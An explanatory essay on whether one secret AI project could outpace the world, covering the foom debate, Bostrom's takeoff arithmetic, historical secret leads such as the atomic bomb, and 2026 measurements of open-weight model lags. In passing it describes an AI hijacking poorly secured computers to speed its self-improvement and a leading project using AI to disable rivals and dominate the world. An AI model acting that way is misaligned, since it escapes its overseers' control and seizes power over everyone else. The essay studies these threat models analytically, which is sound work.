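# Can a single secret project sustain a large technological lead over the rest of the world?

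## What would it take for one AI project to outrun the world?

A technological lead is the gap between whoever is best at building something and everybody else. States and companies have long used secrecy to keep such gaps open. Since the 2000s, a small group of economists, philosophers and AI researchers has debated whether artificial intelligence would let them do so on a much larger scale. In the scenario they debate, one company or government develops AI in secret, uses it to develop better AI, and gets so far ahead that nobody else can catch up.

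A lead can be measured in time or in capability, and at least one well-known mistake in this debate came from substituting one for the other. A lead in time is how long a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. A lead in capability is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. The faster the technology improves, the larger the capability lead that a given lead in time produces. If a technology doubles in power every two years, a follower two years behind has half of what the leader has. If it doubles every two months, the same two years amount to twelve doublings, and the leader is about 4,000 times as capable.

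It also matters what a lead depends on. A project may rely on hoarding, which means keeping discoveries for its own use instead of publishing or selling them. In AI, a project would hoard algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply) and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A project may also lead because it owns what others lack, above all compute, the computing power used to develop, train and run AI, which anyone who steals a method would still need in order to use it.

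In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls a lead large enough to change who runs the world a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage, technological or otherwise, that makes complete world domination possible. A project could have such an advantage without using it. The advantage must also belong to a single party. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, that AI could outweigh all human effort in the world without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if many different parties controlled the copies of the AI.

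Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, lists Bostrom's categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A local takeoff happens within one project, which gets far ahead of the rest of the world, while a global takeoff is spread across many projects and the wider economy.

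### Growth inside one project, or across an economy

The idea that AI could behave differently from earlier technologies goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outperformed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and those could design better ones again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term very broadly, for cases ranging from humans still doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it.

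Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought the feedback loop could run within a single machine. Each scientific discovery already helps with the next, but the brains doing the work have stayed the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would improve the researcher too. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared this to the difference between collecting interest on a fixed investment, where returns grow linearly (y = mt), and reinvesting the interest, where growth is exponential (dy/dt = my). He expected such a process either to fizzle, because each improvement yields too little further improvement, or to explode. Gradual growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader commented that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't determine how fast growth would be. That seems right, since a savings account follows the same equation and grows slowly.

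Yudkowsky also had other reasons to expect a jump. He imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents a great many. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but every later improvement would run on ten thousand times as much hardware. He expected another jump once an AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks.

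Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement). Hanson summarised the claim as being that a single AI could go within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. He doubted the growth mathematics, but said his main objection was to the assumption of locality, that this growth would happen in one place.

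Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor reading the business plan of a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to sell almost nothing, keep improving the tools in private, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart gathered a skilled team around the idea and in 1968 showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had apparently not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate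 across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak recursion, meaning that too little of what the team produced improved its ability to produce more.

One case can't decide between those two readings. But Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks and common standards narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own. Hanson thought history supported him, because farming and industry had produced far less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, whose winner seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors. He attributed the change mainly to information becoming harder to contain.

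Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of AI is architecture and how much is content. Hanson defined architecture as a system's most important and least modular features, and content as the many small modular pieces it accumulates. He argued that if progress is mostly content, and developers work to common standards and share the pieces, the whole AI sector can grow very fast without any one project pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture comes from deep insights. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could trade much content, since each would store what it had learned in a form the others couldn't read. Hanson replied that academics neglect compatibility because they want to write papers, and that commercial software developers work much harder at it.

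Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed secrecy only briefly. Yudkowsky remarked that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument as well as a one-week takeoff. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". The subject deserved more discussion, because a project would depend heavily on secrecy during a two-year takeoff, whereas in a one-week takeoff nobody has time to copy anything and secrecy only has to cover the period before.

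### How six months can be enough

Bostrom gave most of his attention to this middle range, where the outcome is least obvious. Copying helps followers catch up because they don't have to invent everything themselves, but this advantage doesn't necessarily keep growing as the gap widens. Bostrom compared a follower to a racing cyclist who is sheltered by the riders ahead but loses that shelter after falling too far behind. A distant follower may not understand what it sees well enough to use it, or the leader may have moved to a technical platform whose advances don't transfer to older ones. A leader far enough ahead might also stop its leaks or sabotage its rivals. If an AI did its own research, and its parts were as loyal to the whole as Bostrom expected, competitors would have no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe.

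He thought that even a rival who watched the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. A reader in Grace's group wondered why a rival with that much access wouldn't just run the leader's code. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's hardware, and that rivals take a while to admit their own approach has lost.

Bostrom took lags of a few months to a few years as typical, based on a table of past technology races, and asked what effect such a lag would have. His example depends on the crossover point, after which an AI contributes most of the work of improving itself. In the example, a takeoff lasts twelve months, crossover comes at month nine, and one project starts six months before the next.

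| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human level | Six months short of human level |
| 6 | Three months before crossover | Human level |
| 9 | Crossover | Six months before crossover |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Three months before crossover |
| 15 | Finished three months ago | Crossover |

The leader finishes at month 12, three months before the follower reaches crossover, and could use that time to disable the follower. The lead is still six months, as it was at the start, but far more now happens in six months.

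Much depends on when crossover occurs. If the leader reaches it at month three, with nine months still to go, the follower reaches it at month nine, when the leader still has three months left. Bostrom had a reason for placing the fast part late. In his simple model, capability I grows at a rate that depends on the effort going into the system and on how hard each further gain is. Before crossover, people supply a constant effort c, gains get easier as the system improves, and dI/dt = cI, with capability doubling every 18 months. From crossover on, the AI adds its own effort, and dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of crossover.

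Now put a second project on the same curve, six months behind. As the leader passes crossover it is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower. By the time the leader has made its thousandfold gain, the follower has not quite quadrupled from its own crossover level, and the ratio is about 260. (Bostrom offered the equation as an illustration only. Physical limits would bend the curve before it ran off to infinity at month 18.)

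The constant c combines the work of the project and the rest of the world. This is a difficulty because, as Grace noted, if most of the improvement before crossover comes from outside, the outside world is presumably improving about as fast as the project during that period.

Hanson made a similar argument against Bostrom in 2014. He argued that to pull away, a small project has to improve software faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. Better software makes it easier to write better software, but that is true outside the project too. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and Hanson thought that would take far more invention than an effort the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. A project that keeps others from building on its gains also gives up the income it would need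 to grow.

Hanson questions whether a small project would reach crossover on its own, but his objection doesn't refute Bostrom's arithmetic. If a project does reach crossover well before anyone else, six months can be decisive.

### Selling discoveries or sitting on them

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, based a case for gradual takeoff largely on the point about income. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

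Christiano wrote in a guest section of Grace's post that a technology is worth more when more people can use it, so a small group with an advance will usually sell or lease it, which pays for more research. A group that uses its advance only in its own laboratory earns nothing from it, so it can afford less compute and fewer researchers each year than rivals who sell, and it falls behind. In wartime, a sale may arm the enemy, but even then he expected coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions remained.

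Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump. One reader thought this bar too high, since a project might need to overpower only the world's armies, or could steal what it couldn't make. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. He did allow that if AI research suddenly went from a small part of what matters to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. That would require almost everyone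 to have misjudged the value of what the company owned.

The weak spot in the argument is that a project can sell its products while keeping its methods secret. Search engines have earned money for decades from methods their owners keep private, and an AI company can likewise sell answers without publishing how it produces them. A government doesn't have to sell anything, because it can tax a growing economy to pay for the project. Christiano's doubts were about companies. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes him agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

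### Why a lead in time shrinks when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in 2019 that a project that hoarded its technology could win even in a gradual takeoff. Like Christiano, he assumed a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution began, a 30-year lead over everyone else would plausibly have been enough to take over the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and technology projects quite often have leads that long. He thought a project might keep its lead for a few years with funding from investors or a parent company. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than AI research, and thought a corporation could keep secrets more easily than a national economy could.

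In January 2021 he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. Commenters had attacked the claim that a project could hold its lead, but as far as he could tell, none of them had noticed this mistake.

Suppose a field makes 10 discoveries a year, world domination takes a lead of 300 discoveries, and the leading project has hoarded 30. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold while the hoard stays at 30, the project still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

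| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries in the field per year | 10 | 100 |
| Lead needed for domination | 300 discoveries = 30 years | 300 discoveries = 3 years |
| Lead the project has | 30 discoveries = 3 years | 30 discoveries = 0.3 years |

The 2019 argument in effect compared the project's 3-year lead from before the speed-up with the 3-year lead needed afterwards. But a faster field divides both the lead the project has and the lead it needs by the same amount, so the project still has only a tenth of what it needs. To be 3 years ahead after the speed-up, it must have hoarded 300 discoveries, ten times as many as before. Kokotajlo's revised view is therefore that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a 3-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching one from 3 years to 30 would have been in the 20th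 century.

Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the car in front stays three seconds ahead. Projects that keep all their discoveries secret and rely only on their own behave like this. If a strong wind, representing public discoveries, supplies most of the push to both cars, the distance grows only slightly, and at the new speed the car behind covers it in much less than three seconds. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader makes 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public ones.

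Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible. One reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that AI may not speed up much, so a project could hoard more discoveries before losing them. Kokotajlo agreed, but couldn't say whether this was enough to offset the automatic shrinking. He also guessed that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. That guess looks generous on the invented numbers. A project that adds 30 of the field's 100 yearly discoveries to a hoard of 30 needs nine years to reach 300, even if nobody steals or rediscovers any of them. The guess holds with numbers like these only if the hoarded discoveries help the project make new ones, so that its share of new discoveries rises over time.

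After Bostrom's crossover point, an AI does most of the work of improving itself. This feedback speeds up the leader's own progress, so a six-month lead stays six months long while the gap in capability grows faster and faster. Hanson and Christiano expect most of the acceleration to come from discoveries that competitors can buy or copy. In that case, the leader speeds up along with everyone else, and its lead in time shrinks.

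## How long did secret technological leads last in the past?

Bostrom's estimate that leaders are typically a few months to a few years ahead came mainly from races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first of these, the race to build an atomic bomb, is also the best-documented attempt to keep a technology secret. The United States first tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union on August 29, 1949. The American lead lasted 49 months, although Soviet spies had been reporting on the work since 1941.

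### Spies, publication and uranium

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian help, was very large for a secret effort. According to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), it employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $1.8 billion. Only 8 percent of that paid for scientific work. Most of the money went into plants that made material for bombs, either by separating out uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or by producing plutonium, an artificial element.

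The Manhattan Project's security forces listened to phone calls and read mail, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). Several people there were spying for the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, described the implosion bomb to the Soviets in October 1944. In this design, conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team, had given them a much more detailed account by October 1945, and the machinist David Greenglass supplied information about the explosive charges. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that another spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years.

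A few facts learned earlier in the war may have helped the Soviet project more than the drawings did. Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor couldn't run on natural uranium, because they had considered only designs that mixed the uranium evenly with the material that slows neutrons. In March 1943, Soviet intelligence learned that the Americans and British were working on natural-uranium reactors, and that such reactors would make plutonium for a bomb. The physicists went back to the problem and almost immediately found the right layout, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after the breakthroughs.

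A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviets one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mostly because they learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the US government published the information. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on a book by the historian David Holloway, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without espionage. On these estimates, the American monopoly would have lasted roughly five to seven years without the spies. The Soviets also needed scientists who could use the intelligence. Vladimir Shamberg, in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), objects to Russian accounts that credit the bomb mainly to intelligence officers, and points out that Soviet physicists were using Europe's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator, by 1937.

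The Americans also disclosed a good deal openly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected its scientists to talk once they dispersed, so he commissioned a public report to make clear what was still secret. The Smyth Report came out on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion. Ord thinks it helped the Soviets relatively little, because they already knew much of it, though they could use it to check their spies' reports. The Soviets also compared two editions sentence by sentence and inferred that reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and suppress it, was an important problem, because the censor had cut a remark about it from the second edition.

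Once the United States had used the bomb, no security measure could have hidden that it worked. Until then, Lavrentii Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were disinformation meant to make the Soviet Union waste a huge amount of money. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943. After Hiroshima, Stalin told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, many of them prisoners.

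The dates suggest that this late commitment mattered more than access to a working design. The United States made the bomb a top priority in September 1942 and tested one 34 months later. The Soviet Union made it a top priority in August 1945 and took 48 months, despite having detailed descriptions of a working design. By this count, about 35 months of the American lead came from prioritizing the bomb sooner and 14 from building it faster. Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

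After 1945, the Soviets still needed much of their time to build up industry and obtain uranium ore. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. In 1943 the Soviets had only a couple of tonnes, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. Kurchatov thought that uranium seized in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, which matches the lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying. A spy probably told Moscow about the uranium scheme in early 1945, but the Soviets still had to find ore. This part of the American lead held up better against espionage because it depended on a resource that others lacked. It couldn't last indefinitely either, because low-grade uranium ore is common.

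American officials badly overestimated how long their atomic monopoly would last. *The Principal Uncertainty*, Vincent Houghton's 2013 dissertation on American atomic intelligence, reports that the consensus date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the probable one. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to guess later dates, which were less accurate. Groves, whose estimates in late 1945 ran from 5 to 20 years, was right about the obstacles, but he underestimated how much Stalin could force out of a ruined economy and seems to have ignored Soviet spying altogether. Houghton adds that the forecasts were so reassuring that officials felt no urgency to improve the intelligence service that produced them. A leader that knows little about a rival's programme may therefore plan around a lead it doesn't have.

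### Why the monopoly did not bring domination

Four years as the only country with the atomic bomb didn't give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, largely because it had very few bombs. Carnegie Quarterly gives the stockpile as 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. At around 20,000 tons of TNT each, the nine bombs of 1946 amounted to 180,000 tons. Allied air forces had dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Germany and occupied Europe during the war, and Germany had fought on until armies overran it. The comparison is rough, because an atomic bomb destroys a city far more suddenly. The American stockpile reached about 300 in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

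The weapons were also hard to deliver. In the late 1940s, only a few dozen specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them, and the planes needed bases within reach of Soviet cities. These slow propeller aircraft would have had to get past Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns.

Readers in Grace's online group disagreed about whether an attack could have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities immediately and building more bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have provoked Stalin into overrunning the rest of Europe. The stockpile figures support the second view for at least the first two or three years.

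The bomb brought the United States little political advantage short of war. American leaders never settled on a strategy for using it to extract concessions. Stalin expected threats and took a harder line to avoid looking intimidated, and he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly. He also knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had, so espionage reduced the value of their lead before it helped to end it.

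A similar lead in software might give a larger advantage. The United States had to manufacture each atomic bomb, and years passed between the first and the hundredth. The owner of a program can copy it immediately and run as many copies as the available computing power allows.

### Six races between the superpowers

Bostrom listed six technologies that both superpowers considered important and estimated how far the slower one lagged. The gaps range from one month to five years, with a median of 20 months. The table's last column counts three of these gaps differently.

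| Race | First, by Bostrom's dates | Bostrom's gap (months) | Gap with another milestone (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 | 9, if the Soviet test of 1953 counts |
| Satellite | Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 | 10, if only orbital flights count |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 | 15, with the Soviet Union first, if full-range tests count |
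| Multiple-warhead missile | United States | 60 | 60 |
| Median | | 20 | 12.5 |

The fusion bomb shows how hard it is to say when two countries have the same capability. The Soviet device of August 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission, and Ord describes a 1955 test as the first true Soviet fusion bomb. Bostrom's figure of 36 months for the American lead is measured from the American test of 1952 to that later Soviet test. The 1952 device was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. Measuring the lead in usable weapons would require different dates for both countries.

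Which country won the missile race depends on the milestone used. Bostrom's table has the United States getting an intercontinental missile in 1959 and the Soviet Union in 1960, which fits the dates when the missiles entered service. Grace (2020) dates the first successful test to August 1957, with the Soviet R-7. An American missile first flew its full range in November 1958. In human spaceflight, the choice of milestone changes the length of the Soviet lead. Alan Shepard followed Yuri Gagarin into space within a month, but Gagarin had orbited the Earth and Shepard's 15-minute flight did not. John Glenn became the first American to orbit in February 1962.

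Even on Bostrom's own dates, the median lead of 20 months isn't typical, because three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. He also chose technologies that both superpowers were working hard to develop, which keeps the gaps short. He left out landing people on the Moon, where the United States has led since 1969 and secrecy had almost nothing to do with it. Counting only the nearest rival shortens the gaps as well. France tested a fission bomb 15 years after the United States, and China 19 years after.

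### A cipher, an aircraft and a spinning machine

Some technologies stay secret even after outsiders have caught up. Traditional ciphers require the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that this should be possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related method for agreeing on secret keys in 1974.

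GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret until 1997, long after outsiders had independently rediscovered it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT described the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ's lead in working methods lasted two to four years, and the agency made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. The discovery required a few able mathematicians interested in the right question, but no factory or rare material. Others may rediscover algorithmic secrets in AI the same way, although testing them often takes far more compute.

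Part of the theory behind stealth aircraft was public before the first one flew. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves, and engineers at the American company Lockheed later used it to design aircraft that reflect very little radar back to its source. Their F-117 entered service secretly in 1983. The US Air Force acknowledged it in 1988, making its faceted shape public, and in 1999 Serbian forces shot one down and could examine the wreckage.

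The United States brought the F-117 stealth fighter into service in 1983 and disclosed it in 1988, but China didn't have a stealth fighter in service until 2017, and Russia didn't until 2020. The American lead therefore lasted 34 years, 29 of them after disclosure. Building a stealth fighter takes special materials, very precise manufacturing and years of testing, and rivals couldn't get these from photographs of the aircraft. The lead also lasted partly because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and for a decade afterwards no rival could pay for a serious attempt.

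Britain tried to stop both machines and skilled workers from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 and banned the export of textile machinery from 1774. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, memorized the designs and left for America in 1789. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already owned copies of such machines but couldn't get them to work well. Slater rebuilt them, and they were spinning cotton by the end of 1790, about 21 years after Arkwright's patent. Parliament lifted the emigration restrictions in 1824 and the machinery export ban in 1843.

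The bans may have delayed the technology's spread, since Brown's useless copies show how much depended on experienced workers. But thousands of people knew how to run the machines, and any of them could leave by ship. The leads in Bostrom's older examples lasted much longer. By his account, China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years and punished anyone who revealed it with death. He takes such cases as evidence that technology now spreads faster than it used to.

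### Sudden jumps and lasting leads

People who expect AI to produce a runaway leader often think the lead will come with a sudden jump in ability. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace led, looked for such jumps in 37 trends from the history of other technologies, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. Its researchers extended each trend forward and checked whether any single event far exceeded it. Grace called an event a large, robust discontinuity if it clearly added more progress at once than the old trend would have added in another century.

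Grace examined 37 technological trends and found ten jumps worth more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Five more events were worth between 10 and 100 years, and another 48 departed from trends too unclear to support a firm judgement. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, these counts can't be used to estimate how common jumps are in technology generally. Grace warned that much of the data was unreliable, though she expected the broad picture to hold after corrections.

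Nuclear weapons were among the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as effective as TNT by weight to twice as effective. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Physicists had discovered a new source of energy only a few years before, governments had spent enormous sums on it, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work.

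But Grace measured each jump against the technology's own past, and how long a lead lasts depends on how soon somebody else can do the same thing. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Aircraft had been improving for years, and their range had just become long enough to cross an ocean. Several teams were preparing for the same flight, so the winners were not far ahead of their competitors despite the jump in the record. The intercontinental missile is another of the ten, and the second superpower to fly one over its full range did so 15 months after the first.

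Some of the longest leads in the study were held by inventions that few people wanted to copy. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. It ran at a loss for years, and its owners eventually sold it for use in laying telegraph cable.

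## How quickly do rivals catch up in AI, and can secrecy slow them?

In early December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best one on sale. Only one of the six gaps in Bostrom's table of superpower races is shorter. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Many Chinese developers release models this way, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable at a given time) private and sell access. People therefore often use the open-weight lag to estimate the Chinese lag, though the two can differ. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

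### Three months or nine

These figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high on an index of AI progress to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Moonshot had already introduced the model on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), and using that date instead of the weights' release gives a lag of 52 days.

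The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a longer lag when it tested hacking skills alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network attacks, which take long chains of correct steps, it matched only a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But two American models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

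The largest recent figure for the lag is a forecast. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. That is about three times the lag Raschka measured a week later.

Raschka and AISI could compare only models that companies had released, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company held a model back for three months and Moonshot released its own at once, the real gap would be three months longer than the measured one. Moonshot may hold models back too, so outsiders can't tell how far off the measured gap is. The measured lags therefore put no upper limit on the lead of a project that releases nothing.

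The capability gap created by a given time lag depends on how fast the leaders are improving. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A follower *n* months behind on that curve has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(n/3.6), so a nine-month lag is 2.5 doublings, or a factor of about 5.7. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, so a model nine months behind would have a horizon of just under five hours.

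| Estimate | Lag | Gap in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 93 days | 1.8-fold |
| AISI, short security tasks | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | 7 months | 3.8-fold |
| Ahmed, forecast | up to 9 months | up to 5.7-fold |

If horizons doubled only every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, a nine-month lag would mean a 2.4-fold gap in horizons. So when doubling speeds up, a follower can cut its lag in months and still be further behind in capability. This conversion is rough because it assumes that followers move along the same curve as leaders. Being able to do software tasks 5.7 times as long also doesn't give a country a proportional gain in power.

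### Two surprises from China

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Many people changed their minds on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory little known in the West, released its R1 model.

R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of the first one, o1, 130 days earlier. The company hid o1's raw reasoning and didn't publish its training method, but everyone could see that the approach worked, and several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train R1. Its guess for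 o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as many.

The second surprise was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. K3 came out only 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

K3's lag depends heavily on the test. It beat both American models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, but lagged far behind on very hard mathematics. In a joint British and American government assessment of cyberattack ability, it scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind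 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. By Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and added that "the months are denser now", apparently meaning that more progress happens in each one.

K3 also fell quickly, from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

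### Inventing, imitating, hiring and distilling

Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. Some real gaps are at least that large. For example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A new method that helps everyone equally doesn't narrow the gap, so Epoch AI looked for anything that gives a larger benefit to developers with less compute.

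Followers can make their own discoveries. DeepSeek invented a way to cut the memory a running model needs and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A shortage of compute may also push developers to try riskier ideas. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions also save more at larger scale, which favours richer laboratories. Those laboratories can also offer higher salaries. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thought the richer laboratories were more likely to innovate faster.

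The basic know-how has nonetheless spread widely. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its model entirely on Chinese chips.

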